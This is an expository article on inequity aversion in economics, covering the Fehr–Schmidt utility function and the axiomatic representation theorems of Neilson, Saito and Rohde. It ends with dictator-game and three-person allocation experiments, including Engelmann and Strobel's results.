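# Inequity aversion from axioms: models that rank allocations and models that rank menus

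## Allocations, menus and the Fehr–Schmidt utility function

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes strong enough that a person will give up money to reduce the inequality. Economists developed the idea to explain behaviour in laboratory games, the simplest of which is the dictator game. One person, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much to pass to a recipient, who has no say. Neither knows who the other is. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all $10.

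Many dictators give away some of the money. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) report in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* that the average gift is typically between 10 and 25 percent, with peaks at nothing and at half. The distribution varies considerably between experiments. Forsythe and colleagues found in 1994 that about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, 20 percent gave half and 60 percent gave something in between. Andreoni and Miller found that roughly 40 percent gave nothing, 40 percent gave half and only 20 percent gave something in between. Almost nobody gave more than half.

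We can't tell the dictator's motive from the gift alone. The dictator may dislike the outcome in which one person has $10 and the other has nothing, or may be fine with that outcome if it simply happens but dislike choosing it when a fairer split is available. Theorists have modeled both motives, and the models differ first in what they assume a person ranks.

### Preferences, axioms and representation theorems

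An allocation is a list of payoffs x = (x1, ..., xn), one per person, with the decision maker as person 1. So (6,4) means that the dictator keeps $6 and the recipient gets $4. A preference relation is written ≿, and x ≿ y means that the decision maker finds x at least as good as y. Theorists usually require the relation to be complete (the decision maker can compare any two allocations) and transitive (if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z). A utility function U represents the preference if x ≿ y holds exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y).

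An axiom is a condition on a preference, stated without reference to utility. A representation theorem proves that a preference satisfies a certain list of axioms if and only if a utility function of a certain form represents it. For a simple example, suppose a selfish person's preference is complete and transitive, they always prefer more money for themselves, and they are indifferent between any two allocations that give them the same payoff. Then U(x) = x1 represents the preference, and any preference represented by that function satisfies these conditions.

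Axioms are useful because an experimenter can observe choices but not a utility function. Nearly all the models that Fehr and Schmidt survey start instead from a plausible function. Under a representation theorem, choices satisfy the axioms if and only if a utility function of a given form describes them, so a single pattern of choices that breaks an axiom rules out every function of that form, whatever its parameters. For example, a dictator who strictly prefers (5,5) to (5,0) is not selfish, and no selfish utility function can fit that preference. A good theorem also shows that the parameters are unique, and often which choices would measure them.

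### The Fehr–Schmidt function

The best-known utility function for inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. For two people it is

U(x1, x2) = x1 − α max{x2 − x1, 0} − β max{x1 − x2, 0}.

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Each dollar of the gap lowers person 1's utility by α (envy) if person 1 is behind and by β (guilt) if person 1 is ahead.

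Fehr and Schmidt assume that β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1. They assume β ≤ α because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. They base this on work by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked subjects to rank outcomes that differed in what they and another person received. Requiring β ≥ 0 excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist, but argue that they make almost no difference to the equilibria of the games they study. The upper limit on β is easier to defend, since a person with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead by a dollar.

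The envy parameter α has no such upper bound. Someone who is behind will give up $1 if doing so lowers the other person's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars. At α = 4 this is $1.25, and making that trade is spiteful but hardly absurd.

With n people, person 1 makes the comparison with each of the others and averages the results:

U(x) = x1 − (α/(n−1)) Σ max{xj − x1, 0} − (β/(n−1)) Σ max{x1 − xj, 0},

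where both sums run over the other n − 1 people. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the weight of inequality from growing with the size of the group. Take (6,10,2). Person 1 is $4 behind one person and $4 ahead of the other, so utility is 6 − 2α − 2β. The concern is self-centred: person 1 does not care about gaps between the others as such. The allocations (6,3,3) and (6,1,5) both have utility 6 − 3β, although the other two people are equal in one and far apart in the other.

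Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, proves a representation theorem for a version of this function with a separate α and β for each other person. It also shows how to measure the parameters by finding an equal allocation that the person likes exactly as much as an unequal one. With two people, suppose someone is indifferent between (6,4) and (c,c). Their utility from (6,4) is 6 − 2β, so c = 6 − 2β, and if c is $5.20, β = 0.4. For (4,6), c = 4 − 2α, so if c is $3, α = 0.5.

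### The $10 game and the 1999 parameters

Suppose the dictator gives away s dollars, with s no more than 5. The dictator is then ahead by 10 − 2s, and utility is

10 − s − β(10 − 2s) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)s.

Each dollar given costs a dollar but narrows the lead by two dollars, which is worth 2β. If β is below 1/2 every dollar given is a loss, and the dictator keeps everything. If β is above 1/2 every dollar given is a gain, up to the equal split. Past that point the dictator would be paying to fall behind, so giving stops. Some values:

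| Allocation | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 4 |
| (6,4) | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| (5,5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A dictator is willing to choose the allocation (6,4) only if β is exactly 1/2. That dictator is indifferent among all gifts from $0 to $5, so (6,4) is never the unique best choice.

How many people have β above 1/2? Fehr and Schmidt drew their numbers from the ultimatum game, which is a dictator game with a veto: the recipient, now the responder, can reject the offer, and then both get nothing. A responder offered a share s below one half accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, if s is at least α/(1 + 2α). Observed rejections therefore suggest values of α, and the offers that proposers make suggest values of β. The 1999 paper gives the two parameters separate distributions, and then assumes for simplicity that they are perfectly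 correlated, which yields four types:

| Share of people | α | β | Lowest acceptable offer out of $10 | As dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | $0 | keeps $10 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | $2.50 | keeps $10 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | $3.33 | gives $5 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | $4.44 | gives $5 |

In a footnote, Saito reports α = 2 for the 10 percent of people with the highest α, but the table in Fehr and Schmidt (1999) has 4. The 2 probably comes from a simplified distribution that Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors used in later papers on contracts, with 60 percent of people at α = β = 0 and 40 percent at α = 2 and β = 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt (2009) print the two distributions side by side in *On Inequity Aversion*.

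In that 2009 reply to the critics Binmore and Shaked, Fehr and Schmidt also explain that they chose a distribution of α and β that was consistent with the ultimatum data. They did not estimate it, and they never claimed that it was the only one that would fit. Researchers have since estimated α and β many times, and *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* pools more than 20 years of such work.

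In the dictator game, the four types imply that 60 percent of dictators give nothing and 40 percent give half. This is fairly close to what Andreoni and Miller found, but it is badly wrong for Forsythe's subjects, most of whom gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data clearly refute this prediction. Their remedy is to let guilt grow faster than the lead. If guilt is one eighth of the squared lead, for instance, (6,4) has utility 5.5, while (7,3) and (5,5) both have utility 5, and the dictator gives exactly $4. But such a function is harder to work with and easier to adjust to fit any result. In their 2009 reply, Fehr and Schmidt give both drawbacks as reasons for keeping the linear version, while accepting that it is easier to refute.

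### Three things a person can rank

A theory's primitive is the object it takes as given and observable. The primitive for the Fehr–Schmidt function is a preference over sure allocations such as (6,4). Two other primitives matter below.

The Fehr–Schmidt function alone does not determine preferences over lotteries, such as a fair coin flip between (10,0) and (0,10). Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.6 gets a utility of 4 if they win and −10 if they lose, which averages to −3. But the expected payoffs are $5 each, and the utility of (5,5) is 5. Whether this person likes the coin flip depends on whether they care about equal chances or equal results, and choices among sure allocations cannot reveal which.

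The other is a preference over menus, which are sets of allocations from which the person will choose later, for example {(10,0), (6,4)}. The person ranks menus by which choice they would rather face. A menu with only one allocation, such as {(6,4)}, is called a singleton. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied such preferences for people who may value keeping their options open.

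The independence axiom applies to any objects that can be mixed. It requires that mixing two objects with the same third object does not change their ranking. With sure allocations, mixing means averaging the payoffs. Suppose a dictator likes (10,0) at least as much as (5,5), and mix both with (10,0), giving it a weight of one fifth. Then (10,0) stays the same and (5,5) becomes (6,4), so independence requires the dictator to like (10,0) at least as much as (6,4). If instead the dictator likes (5,5) at least as much as (10,0), mixing both with (5,5) at a weight of four fifths shows that (5,5) must be at least as good as (6,4). In both cases, (6,4) cannot be the strict favourite. This gives the all-or-half result without a utility function and shows that a dictator who strictly prefers to give $4 violates independence.

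Unrestricted independence, though, is too strong even for the Fehr–Schmidt function. Saito points to subjects who, in the $10 game, prefer an equal split, (5,5), to keeping everything, (10,0), but prefer keeping everything to giving it all away, (0,10). Mixing (10,0) half and half with itself gives (10,0), and mixing (0,10) half and half with (10,0) gives (5,5). Independence then implies that these subjects prefer (10,0) to (5,5), contradicting their first preference. Saito's theorem therefore uses a restricted form of the axiom.

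The benchmark for menus is strategic rationality, which means that a person ranks menus by their best element. Adding an option therefore never makes a menu worse, and improves it only if the person would choose that option. Anyone who cares only about the final allocation ranks menus this way, because they know they will later pick the allocation with the highest U and so value the menu at that U. Someone with β = 0.25 values {(10,0), (6,4)} at 7.5, the same as {(10,0)} alone. Someone with β = 0.6 values it at 4.8, the same as {(6,4)} alone.

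It follows that the union of two menus is exactly as good as the better of the two. The converse also holds when menus are finite. Take a complete and transitive ranking of menus with this property and build up any menu one allocation at a time. At each step the larger menu is as good as the better of its two parts, so the finished menu is exactly as good as its best singleton. The ranking of singletons then fixes the ranking of everything else. (Kreps calls the property "revealed preference" and studies people who violate it because they prefer the union to either part.)

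Violations can also go in the other direction. Some experiments let a dictator pay a dollar to leave the game without the recipient learning of it. A dictator who does so chooses {(9,0)} over a menu that contains (10,0). No values of α and β allowed by the Fehr–Schmidt restrictions can account for this choice, since 9(1 − β) is always less than 10(1 − β).

The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) is a consistency condition on choices from a menu, not choices between menus. It requires that adding or removing unchosen options does not reverse a choice between two others. Suppose a dictator picks (10,0) when the only alternative is (8,2), but picks (8,2) when (5,5) is also available. This violates WARP because adding the unchosen option (5,5) reversed the choice. A fixed ranking of allocations cannot produce this pattern unless the dictator is indifferent between (10,0) and (8,2).

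A person's choices can satisfy WARP but violate strategic rationality. Suppose someone always gives $4 when (6,4) is available, but would much rather face the singleton menu {(10,0)}, which doesn't let them give. Their choices from menus are consistent, and an experimenter who observed only those choices would conclude that they prefer (6,4) to (10,0). Only their choices between menus would provide evidence against that conclusion.

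## Axioms on sure allocations that yield the Fehr–Schmidt function

If people care only about who ends up with how much, and chance plays no part, a theory of their choices needs only a ranking of sure allocations, because they choose the highest-ranked allocation from any set they are offered. The Fehr–Schmidt function describes only a few of the possible rankings. The axioms that pick out those few also show which choices would prove the function wrong.

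### Why ordinary separability fails

Much of utility theory starts from an axiom called separability. Suppose two allocations give some of the people the same payoffs. Separability requires the ranking of the two to depend only on the payoffs that differ, so changing a shared payoff, by the same amount in both allocations, never affects the ranking. Debreu proved in 1959 that a continuous preference over lists with at least three components is separable exactly when a sum of separate functions, u1(x1) + u2(x2) + ... + un(xn), represents it. (Every component has to matter to at least one comparison.)

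Neilson (2006), in *Axiomatic reference-dependence in behavior toward others and toward risk*, argues that separability is a poor assumption about people who compare themselves with others. Suppose person 1 prefers (60,60,60) to (60,80,40), and so would transfer $20 from person 2 to person 3 to make those two equal. Separability requires this preference to hold whatever person 1's own payoff is. If that payoff is 50, person 1 must prefer (50,60,60) to (50,80,40), even though the transfer puts person 1 in last place.

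Someone with Fehr–Schmidt utility would accept last place here, because the transfer reduces their total shortfall from 30 to 20 and removes a lead of 10. Their preferences violate separability at lower payoffs. In (30,60,60) person 1 is 30 behind each of the others, and in (30,80,40) they are 50 behind one and 10 behind the other. The total shortfall is 60 in both allocations, so person 1 is indifferent. Separability does not allow this, because person 1 has a strict preference between the same payoffs for the others when their own payoff is 60.

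The conflict is clearer with two people. If α and β are both positive, person 1 prefers (5,5) to (5,8) but prefers (8,8) to (8,5), so whether they want the other person to get 5 or 8 depends on how much they get themselves.

### Neilson's self-referent separability

Neilson replaces the old axiom with self-referent separability. Any allocation can be written as person 1's payoff followed by the gap between each other person's payoff and person 1's, so (60,80,40) becomes a payoff of 60 with gaps of +20 and −20. Self-referent separability is ordinary separability applied to this rewritten list, so it holds gaps fixed instead of payoffs. Neilson states it in two parts.

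One part covers comparisons in which person 1's own payoff is the same in both allocations. If person 1 prefers one set of gaps between the others' payoffs and their own to another set at some own payoff, they must prefer it at every own payoff. For example, if they prefer (60,60,60) to (60,80,40), they must also prefer (30,30,30) to (30,50,10), because the gaps are the same. They need not prefer (30,60,60) to (30,80,40), because the gaps are different.

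The other part covers comparisons in which person 1's own payoff differs between the two allocations but the gap between person 1 and some other person is the same in both. The size of that gap must not affect the preference. Suppose person 1 prefers (60,60,60) to (70,40,70), so they would give up $10, and take $10 from person 3, to give person 2 another $20. Person 3 gets the same as person 1 in both allocations. If person 3 instead gets $5 more than person 1 in both, the allocations become (60,60,65) and (70,40,75), and person 1 must still prefer the first.

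Neilson proves that, with at least two other people, a complete, transitive and continuous preference satisfies self-referent separability if and only if a function of this form represents it:

U(x) = u1(x1) + u2(x2 − x1) + ... + un(xn − x1).

Neilson numbers the decision maker 0 and writes the first term as u0(x0). The functions are unique up to a common change of scale and added constants. Neilson also assumes that each person's payoff matters in at least one comparison. This assumption excludes purely selfish people, who make up 30 percent of the population in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, although the formula could describe them with constant functions of the gaps.

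The proof is a change of variables. Let f map an allocation to its rewritten list, f(x) = (x1, x2 − x1, ..., xn − x1), and let the new ranking order these lists as the person ranks the allocations they came from. The new ranking is complete, transitive and continuous because the old one is. Self-referent separability of the old ranking is the same condition as ordinary separability of the new one. By Debreu's theorem, the new ranking therefore has a utility function that is a sum of one term per component. Substituting x1 and the gaps xi − x1 for the components gives the formula.

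Debreu's theorem is also why the result requires at least two other people. With only one, the rewritten list has two components, own payoff and a single gap, and separability is too weak to imply that utility is a sum of a term for each. Any utility that always rises with own payoff at a given gap, and always falls as the gap widens, satisfies both parts of the axiom, however own payoff and gap interact. The theorem for other-regarding preferences therefore does not cover the ordinary dictator game, which has one recipient. The second half of Neilson's paper applies the axiom to a gambler, with initial wealth in the role of own payoff, and adds a further condition because the same problem arises there.

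Neilson's theorem, which he presents as an axiomatisation of the Fehr–Schmidt form, covers a much wider class of functions. The Fehr–Schmidt function is the case in which u1(x1) = x1 and each other function is two straight lines meeting at a gap of zero. The theorem does not restrict the shape of these functions, so it also allows guilt proportional to the squared lead, which can make a dictator give exactly $4 out of $10. It even covers people who don't care about inequality. The total x1 + x2 + x3 equals 3x1 + (x2 − x1) + (x3 − x1), so someone who only wants to maximise the total satisfies self-referent separability, as well as ordinary separability. Choices can therefore be inconsistent with the Fehr–Schmidt function and still satisfy all of Neilson's axioms.

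The axiom does exclude a dependence on the general level of payoffs. Neilson points out that if person 1 approves of taking $20 from one person and giving it to another, person 1 must still approve when everybody receives an extra $100. Neilson finds it hard to see why they wouldn't, since the transfer does not involve person 1 and affects their rank in the same way whatever their own payoff is.

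The broader requirement, that two sets of dollar gaps rank the same way at every own payoff, is easier to doubt. Suppose person 1 thinks in ratios. For each other person, they divide the larger of the two payoffs by the smaller, and they want the sum of these ratios to be low. In (20,40,10) the ratios are 2 and 2, which sum to 4. In (20,55,19) they are 2.75 and about 1.05, which sum to 3.8, so person 1 prefers (20,55,19). If everyone gets another $1,000, the sums become about 2.030 for (1020,1040,1010) and 2.035 for (1020,1055,1019), and the preference reverses. These preferences are not obviously unreasonable, but neither Neilson's formula nor the Fehr–Schmidt function can describe them.

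Neilson cites as evidence for the axiom the psychological study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman that Fehr and Schmidt also relied on. They estimated several functions, including a sum of quadratics in each person's payoff and a sum of quadratics in the leads and shortfalls, and preferred the second. Neilson calls this evidence weak because it compares only quadratic functions.

### Saito's three axioms

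Replacing the curves in Neilson's model with straight lines requires an axiom about mixtures. In a lemma for a theorem about lotteries, Saito proves that three axioms on sure allocations are equivalent to the Fehr–Schmidt function with a separate α and β for each of the other people.

Saito's first axiom, rationality, requires the preference to be complete, transitive and continuous. It also requires that among equal allocations more is better, so person 1 prefers (6,6) to (5,5). Continuity here means that if x is better than y and y is better than z, some mixture of x and z that is mostly x is better than y, and some mixture that is mostly z is worse than y.

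Under the inequality aversion axiom, person 1 must find an allocation in which everyone gets 0 at least as good as one in which a single other person gets either 1 or −1 and everyone else gets 0. A selfish person satisfies the axiom because it allows indifference.

The remaining axiom is a restricted form of independence. A dictator who prefers (5,5) to (10,0) and (10,0) to (0,10) violates full independence, which requires (5,5) to rank between the other two because it is their average.

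The problem comes from averaging allocations with opposite inequalities. The recipient is behind in (10,0) and ahead in (0,10), and in the mixture the two gaps cancel. Saito therefore calls two allocations quasi-comonotonic if nobody is ahead of person 1 in one of them and behind person 1 in the other. Ties are allowed, so an equal allocation is quasi-comonotonic with every allocation. The printed definition excludes a reversal in only one direction, but Saito's explanation and the lemma require excluding both. Quasi-comonotonic independence then requires that, if z is quasi-comonotonic with x and with y, mixing each of x and y with z in the same proportions does not change their ranking.

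According to the lemma, a preference over sure allocations satisfies rationality, inequality aversion and quasi-comonotonic independence if and only if there are numbers αi ≥ 0 and βi ≥ 0, one pair for each other person i, such that

U(x) = x1 − Σ (αi max{xi − x1, 0} + βi max{x1 − xi, 0})

represents it, where the sum runs over everyone except person 1.

When independence is restricted to quasi-comonotonic allocations, a dictator can strictly prefer the equal split but still can't strictly prefer to give $4. The recipient is never ahead in (10,0), (6,4) or (5,5), so these allocations are all quasi-comonotonic with each other. The argument against (6,4) as a strict favourite uses only mixtures of (10,0) and (5,5), so it still applies.

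### The proof for two people

It is easy to check that the function satisfies the axioms, but harder to derive the function from them. With two people, the key step in the derivation is to split an allocation (x1, x2) into an equal part, (x1, x1), and a gap, (0, x2 − x1).

1. Find α and β. By inequality aversion (0,1) is no better than (0,0). Continuity and independence together rule out the possibility that (0,1) is worse than every equal allocation, however poor. So somewhere on the way down from (0,0) there is an equal allocation (−α,−α) that person 1 likes exactly as much as (0,1). Since more is better among equal allocations, α cannot be negative. In the same way there is a β ≥ 0 such that person 1 is indifferent between (0,−1) and (−β,−β).

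2. Scale the gap. Mixing an allocation with (0,0) just shrinks it. Independence applies, because (0,0) is an equal allocation. Giving (0,1) and (−α,−α) a weight of one half each time shows that (0,1/2) is exactly as good as (−α/2,−α/2), and any other weight works equally well. Independence holds in both directions, so gaps can grow as well as shrink. For every g ≥ 0, (0,g) is as good as (−αg,−αg), and (0,−g) is as good as (−βg,−βg).

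3. Put the parts back together. Suppose person 1 is behind, and let g = x2 − x1. The allocation (x1, x2) is a half-and-half mixture of (2x1, 2x1) and (0, 2g). By the scaling step (0, 2g) is as good as (−2αg, −2αg). Mix both of these half and half with (2x1, 2x1), which is again an equal allocation, so independence applies. Person 1 must be indifferent between (x1, x2) and (x1 − αg, x1 − αg). If person 1 is ahead by g, the same steps give (x1 − βg, x1 − βg).

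4. Compare. Every allocation now has an equal allocation that is exactly as good. More is better among equal allocations, so person 1 ranks allocations by x1 − α max{x2 − x1, 0} − β max{x1 − x2, 0}, and this is the Fehr–Schmidt function.

For example, the allocation (4,6) is a half-and-half mixture of (8,8) and (0,4). With α = 0.5, person 1 likes (0,4) as much as (−2,−2), and mixing (−2,−2) half-and-half with (8,8) gives (3,3).

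Every mixture in this proof includes an equal allocation. For two people, independence for mixtures with equal allocations is therefore enough, and the proof uses Saito's axiom only to get this property.

### Adding up gaps across people

With three or more people, the axiom must also ensure that the effects of gaps with different people add up. In (6,10,2), for example, person 1 is behind person 2 and ahead of person 3. This allocation splits into (6,6,6), (0,4,0) and (0,0,−4). Each of the last two contains a gap with only one person, so no one is ahead of person 1 in one piece and behind in another, and any two of the three pieces are quasi-comonotonic. Saito writes the allocation as an average of scaled-up pieces and shows that its utility is the sum of the utilities of the three original pieces, 6 − 4α2 − 4β3. If everyone else has equal weight, as in the 1999 function, α2 is α/2 and β3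 is β/2, and the utility is 6 − 2α − 2β.

This step rules out any concern with inequality among the others. Suppose person 1 treats persons 2 and 3 alike, so is indifferent between (6,1,5) and (6,5,1). Mixing each half and half with (6,1,5) gives (6,1,5) and (6,3,3). Persons 2 and 3 have less than person 1 in all of these allocations, so quasi-comonotonic independence applies, and person 1 must be indifferent between (6,1,5) and (6,3,3). Someone who prefers (6,3,3) because the other two are equal violates the axiom.

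A weaker axiom would allow that person's preferences. Saito adapted quasi-comonotonicity from comonotonicity, a condition in David Schmeidler's 1989 theory of decisions under uncertainty. Two allocations are comonotonic if no two people change places between them. Persons 2 and 3 change places between (6,1,5) and (6,5,1), so independence restricted to comonotonic allocations does not apply to this comparison. Quasi-comonotonicity ignores such changes because, Saito argues, a self-centred person cares about their own rank relative to each other person and not about how the others rank among themselves. It therefore allows more mixtures, which makes Saito's independence axiom more demanding than Schmeidler's. Kawanaka (2021), in *Inequality aversion with general payoff function*, likewise describes the axioms of both Saito and Rohde as strong versions of comonotonic independence.

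### Rohde and rank-dependent utility

Rohde (2010), in *A preference foundation for Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion*, gives axioms for exactly the Fehr–Schmidt function and observes that it is a special case of Schmeidler's rank-dependent utility. Saito and Rohde characterised the function independently and at the same time, but from different axioms. Saito notes that Rohde assumes Constant Equivalence and he does not. The name presumably refers to constant equivalents, the usual term in this literature for equal allocations like the (3,3) that matched (4,6) above.

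In rank-dependent utility, the list x1, ..., xn usually contains one person's payoffs in different states of the world, such as rain and sunshine. Utility is a weighted sum of the payoffs, and the weight on a state depends on how its payoff ranks among the others. A pessimist puts extra weight on states with low payoffs. The same mathematics applies if the list contains the payoffs of different people.

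The connection is easiest to see for two people. Rearranging the Fehr–Schmidt function gives

U(x) = (1 − β)x1 + βx2 if person 1 is ahead,

U(x) = (1 + α)x1 − αx2 if person 1 is behind.

In both cases the weights add up to one, and they change only when the order of the two people's payoffs reverses. But when person 1 is behind, the other person's payoff has a negative weight, which represents envy. Schmeidler's theory excludes negative weights because more money in some state of the world should never make a gamble worse.

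De Waegenaere and Wakker (2001), in *Nonmonotonic Choquet integrals*, drop that restriction. They prove that a preference can be represented by a Choquet integral (a rank-dependent weighted sum) with negative weights allowed if and only if it meets four conditions. It must be complete and transitive, it must be continuous, and larger constant lists must rank above smaller ones. Adding the same list to two others must also leave their ranking unchanged, provided all three are comonotonic.

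De Waegenaere and Wakker mainly study income over time, but they also suggest that (10,10,10,10) should sometimes be better for welfare than (11,12,13,15), if the second allocation can cause envy and conflict. The Fehr–Schmidt function gives the same ranking for person 1 if α is high enough. Person 1 is behind the other three people by 1, 2 and 4, so person 1's utility from (11,12,13,15) is 11 − 7α/3, which is below 10 whenever α exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. In the 1999 distribution, 70 percent of people have an α of at least 0.5, so 70 percent would, in person 1's position, turn down a change that makes everyone richer.

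The four conditions also allow functions other than the Fehr–Schmidt function. For example, the Fehr–Schmidt function minus a penalty proportional to the gap between the payoffs of persons 2 and 3 still satisfies all four, because that gap is linear as long as the order of the payoffs stays the same. Quasi-comonotonic independence rules out this penalty, as the case of (6,1,5) and (6,3,3) shows.

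### Measuring α and β

With two people, an experimenter can find α and β from two indifferences, each between an unequal allocation and an equal one. In larger groups, Saito's procedure isolates one other person at a time by giving everyone the same amount except person i, who gets more or less.

Suppose there are three people, and person 1 is indifferent between (10,15,10) and $8.50 each. The $5 shortfall relative to person 2 costs person 1 the equivalent of $1.50, so α2 = 0.3. If person 1 is also indifferent between (10,5,10) and $9 each, the $5 lead costs the equivalent of $1, so β2 = 0.2. The 1999 Fehr–Schmidt function divides α and β by the number of other people, so in its terms α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. Repeating both comparisons with person 3 in the unequal position yields α3 and β3.

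The answers are unique, because if two values of α2 fitted the same preference, person 1 would be indifferent between (10,15,10) and two equal allocations of different sizes, although person 1 prefers the larger. The procedure is awkward for measuring envy, however, because someone with a positive α2 has to reveal it by accepting an allocation that is worse for all three people.

Two indifferences per person are enough to measure the parameters, and the function then makes predictions that an experimenter can check with further questions:

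| Allocation | Equally good equal allocation | What the comparison checks |
|---|---|---|
| (10,15,10) | $8.50 each | used to measure α2 |
| (10,5,10) | $9.00 each | used to measure β2 |
| (10,20,10) | $7.00 each | envy is proportional to the gap |
| (20,25,20) | $18.50 each | only the gap matters, whatever the level of payoffs |
| (10,15,5) | $7.50 each | envy and guilt toward different people add up |

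The last row assumes that person 1 feels the same about person 3 as about person 2. Someone with Neilson's utility function and u1(x1) = x1 could fail the check on (10,20,10), because their envy might grow faster or slower than the gap, but they would pass the other two checks. If u1 is curved, they may also fail those two when the answers are in dollars.

### What the axioms leave open

Saito's lemma is more general than the 1999 Fehr–Schmidt function, which has the same α and β for everybody, with β ≤ α and β < 1. Deriving each of these restrictions requires an additional condition.

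The weights on the other people are equal if preferences are symmetric, meaning that person 1 is indifferent when two of the others swap payoffs. Then (0,1,0) is as good as (0,0,1), so α2 = α3, and the same argument applies to β. Symmetry suits an anonymous laboratory but not a family or an office, where someone may envy a rival and not a friend. Saito's separate weights allow for that. No axiom on a fixed group can justify dividing by n − 1, because that division links a person's preferences in groups of different sizes. To test it, an experimenter would have to measure the same person's envy in both a small group and a large one.

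For β to be no larger than α, person 1 must find a one-dollar lead no worse than a one-dollar shortfall. With two people, this means that (5,4) is at least as good as (5,6). Kawanaka proposes an axiom meant to ensure the strict version, α > β. It takes two payoffs equally far above and below a middle one, and requires that giving person i one of them is worse than giving them the other. But as printed, the axiom does not specify that the higher payoff is the worse one, so it implies only that α and β differ. Adding that requirement fixes the axiom.

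The three axioms don't put an upper limit on β. Saito's rationality axiom makes more money better only when everyone gets more, so someone with β = 1.5 satisfies all three, even though they prefer (0,0), with a utility of 0, to (10,0), with a utility of −5. To exclude this, person 1 must always prefer a higher payoff for themselves when nobody else's payoff changes. This condition is most demanding when person 1 is ahead of everyone, because an extra dollar then adds 1 to utility but also widens every lead. The dollar raises utility only if the βi add up to less than 1. In the 1999 function they add up to β, so the condition requires β < 1. Kawanaka includes this condition in his first axiom, and his theorem states the corresponding restriction as a sum of at most 1.

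Envy needs no such limit. Extra money for person 1 always helps when they are behind, because it also narrows the gap.

### Curved payoffs and other axiomatic approaches

Kawanaka mainly aims to avoid the all-or-half prediction. He replaces each payoff xi in the Fehr–Schmidt function with u(xi), where u is the same increasing function for everyone, so person 1 compares utilities of money rather than amounts. The linear version follows from averaging payoffs, as in Saito's independence axiom. Kawanaka instead gives each person a lottery over prizes and mixes probabilities, so utility is linear in probabilities but u need not be linear in money.

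A concave u, under which each additional dollar is worth less than the last, produces gifts between nothing and half the money. Suppose u is the square root. A dictator who stays ahead then maximises (1 − β)√x1 + β√x2. With $10 to divide, the dictator gives about $4 if β is 0.45 and exactly $1 if β is 0.25. With this u and the β values of the 1999 distribution, 30 percent of dictators would give nothing, 30 percent would give $1 and 40 percent would give $5.

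This dictator violates Saito's independence axiom, since (6,4) is now strictly better than both (10,0) and (5,5). The drawback of the change is that u determines both how much someone gives and how much they dislike risk, so a person's choices between gambles should predict how much they give.

Some work axiomatises concern for others without aiming at the Fehr–Schmidt function. Sandbu's 2003 manuscript also starts from a preference in which rank matters. According to Neilson, the entire ranking of payoffs counts in Sandbu's treatment, whereas in Neilson's it matters only whether each other person is above or below person 1. Sandbu's approach can therefore detect when two of the other people have changed places in the ranking, which neither Neilson's nor Saito's can.

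Karni and Safra (2002) model a person who chooses among random procedures for awarding a single indivisible good. They start with the person's preference over these lotteries and a second ranking of them by fairness. From axioms on the two rankings, they derive a utility function that combines self-interest with a sense of justice. The second ranking lets them separate what the person thinks is fair from what the person chooses, which is impossible with a single ranking of allocations.

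Segal and Sobel depart furthest from sure allocations, assuming in a 1999 discussion paper on reciprocity that players in a game have preferences over strategies as well as outcomes. They give conditions under which a player maximises a weighted sum of their own and their opponents' utilities from outcomes, with weights that depend on how everyone is playing. The weight on an opponent can be positive when the opponent is kind and negative when the opponent is mean, so the same player may prefer (5,5) to (6,2) against a kind opponent and (6,2) to (5,5) against a mean one.

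## How well the Fehr–Schmidt function fits choices among allocations

The cleanest test of the Fehr–Schmidt function is a choice in which one person picks an allocation and nobody else acts. The others cannot threaten or return a favour, so only the payoffs should matter if the theory is right. Most people seem to choose consistently in this setting. Andreoni and Miller varied the cost of giving across several dictator games, and *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) reports that most of their subjects satisfied the axioms of revealed preference. A fixed ranking of allocations can therefore describe most people's choices, but it need not be the Fehr–Schmidt ranking.

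Many people in the dictator game give more than nothing but less than half, which is evidence against the function's linearity. Choices among allocations to three people also test whether the function includes the right motives.

### Three people and three allocations

In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel (2001) asked 376 introductory economics students in Berlin to choose one of three allocations for a group of three. Each student chose once, and the choice counted only if a later random draw made that student the group's decision maker. The table shows six of their ten games, with payoffs in German marks and the decision maker's payoff first. Option A always has the highest total.

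| Game | A | B | C | Chose A / B / C | Fehr–Schmidt choice | Best for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | (5.6, 8.2, 4.6) | (5.6, 8.8, 3.6) | (5.6, 9.4, 2.6) | 84 / 10 / 6% | A | A |
| E | (6.4, 9.4, 2.6) | (6.4, 8.4, 3.2) | (6.4, 7.4, 3.8) | 40 / 24 / 37% | C | C |
| N | (8, 16, 5) | (8, 13, 3) | (8, 10, 1) | 70 / 27 / 3% | C | A |
| Ny | (7, 16, 5) | (8, 13, 3) | (9, 10, 1) | 77 / 13 / 10% | C | A |
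| R | (12, 11, 2) | (12, 8, 3) | (12, 5, 4) | 27 / 20 / 53% | A | C |
| P | (4, 14, 5) | (4, 11, 6) | (4, 8, 7) | 60 / 7 / 33% | C | tie |

Games F and E compare the Fehr–Schmidt function with a theory by Bolton and Ockenfels, in which people care only about their own payoff and their share of the total payoff. Their theory predicts C in F and A in E. Over the two games, 60 percent of choices matched Fehr and Schmidt's prediction and 23 percent matched Bolton and Ockenfels's. But participants chose the Fehr–Schmidt allocation far more often in F, where it had the highest total payoff, than in E, where it had the lowest.

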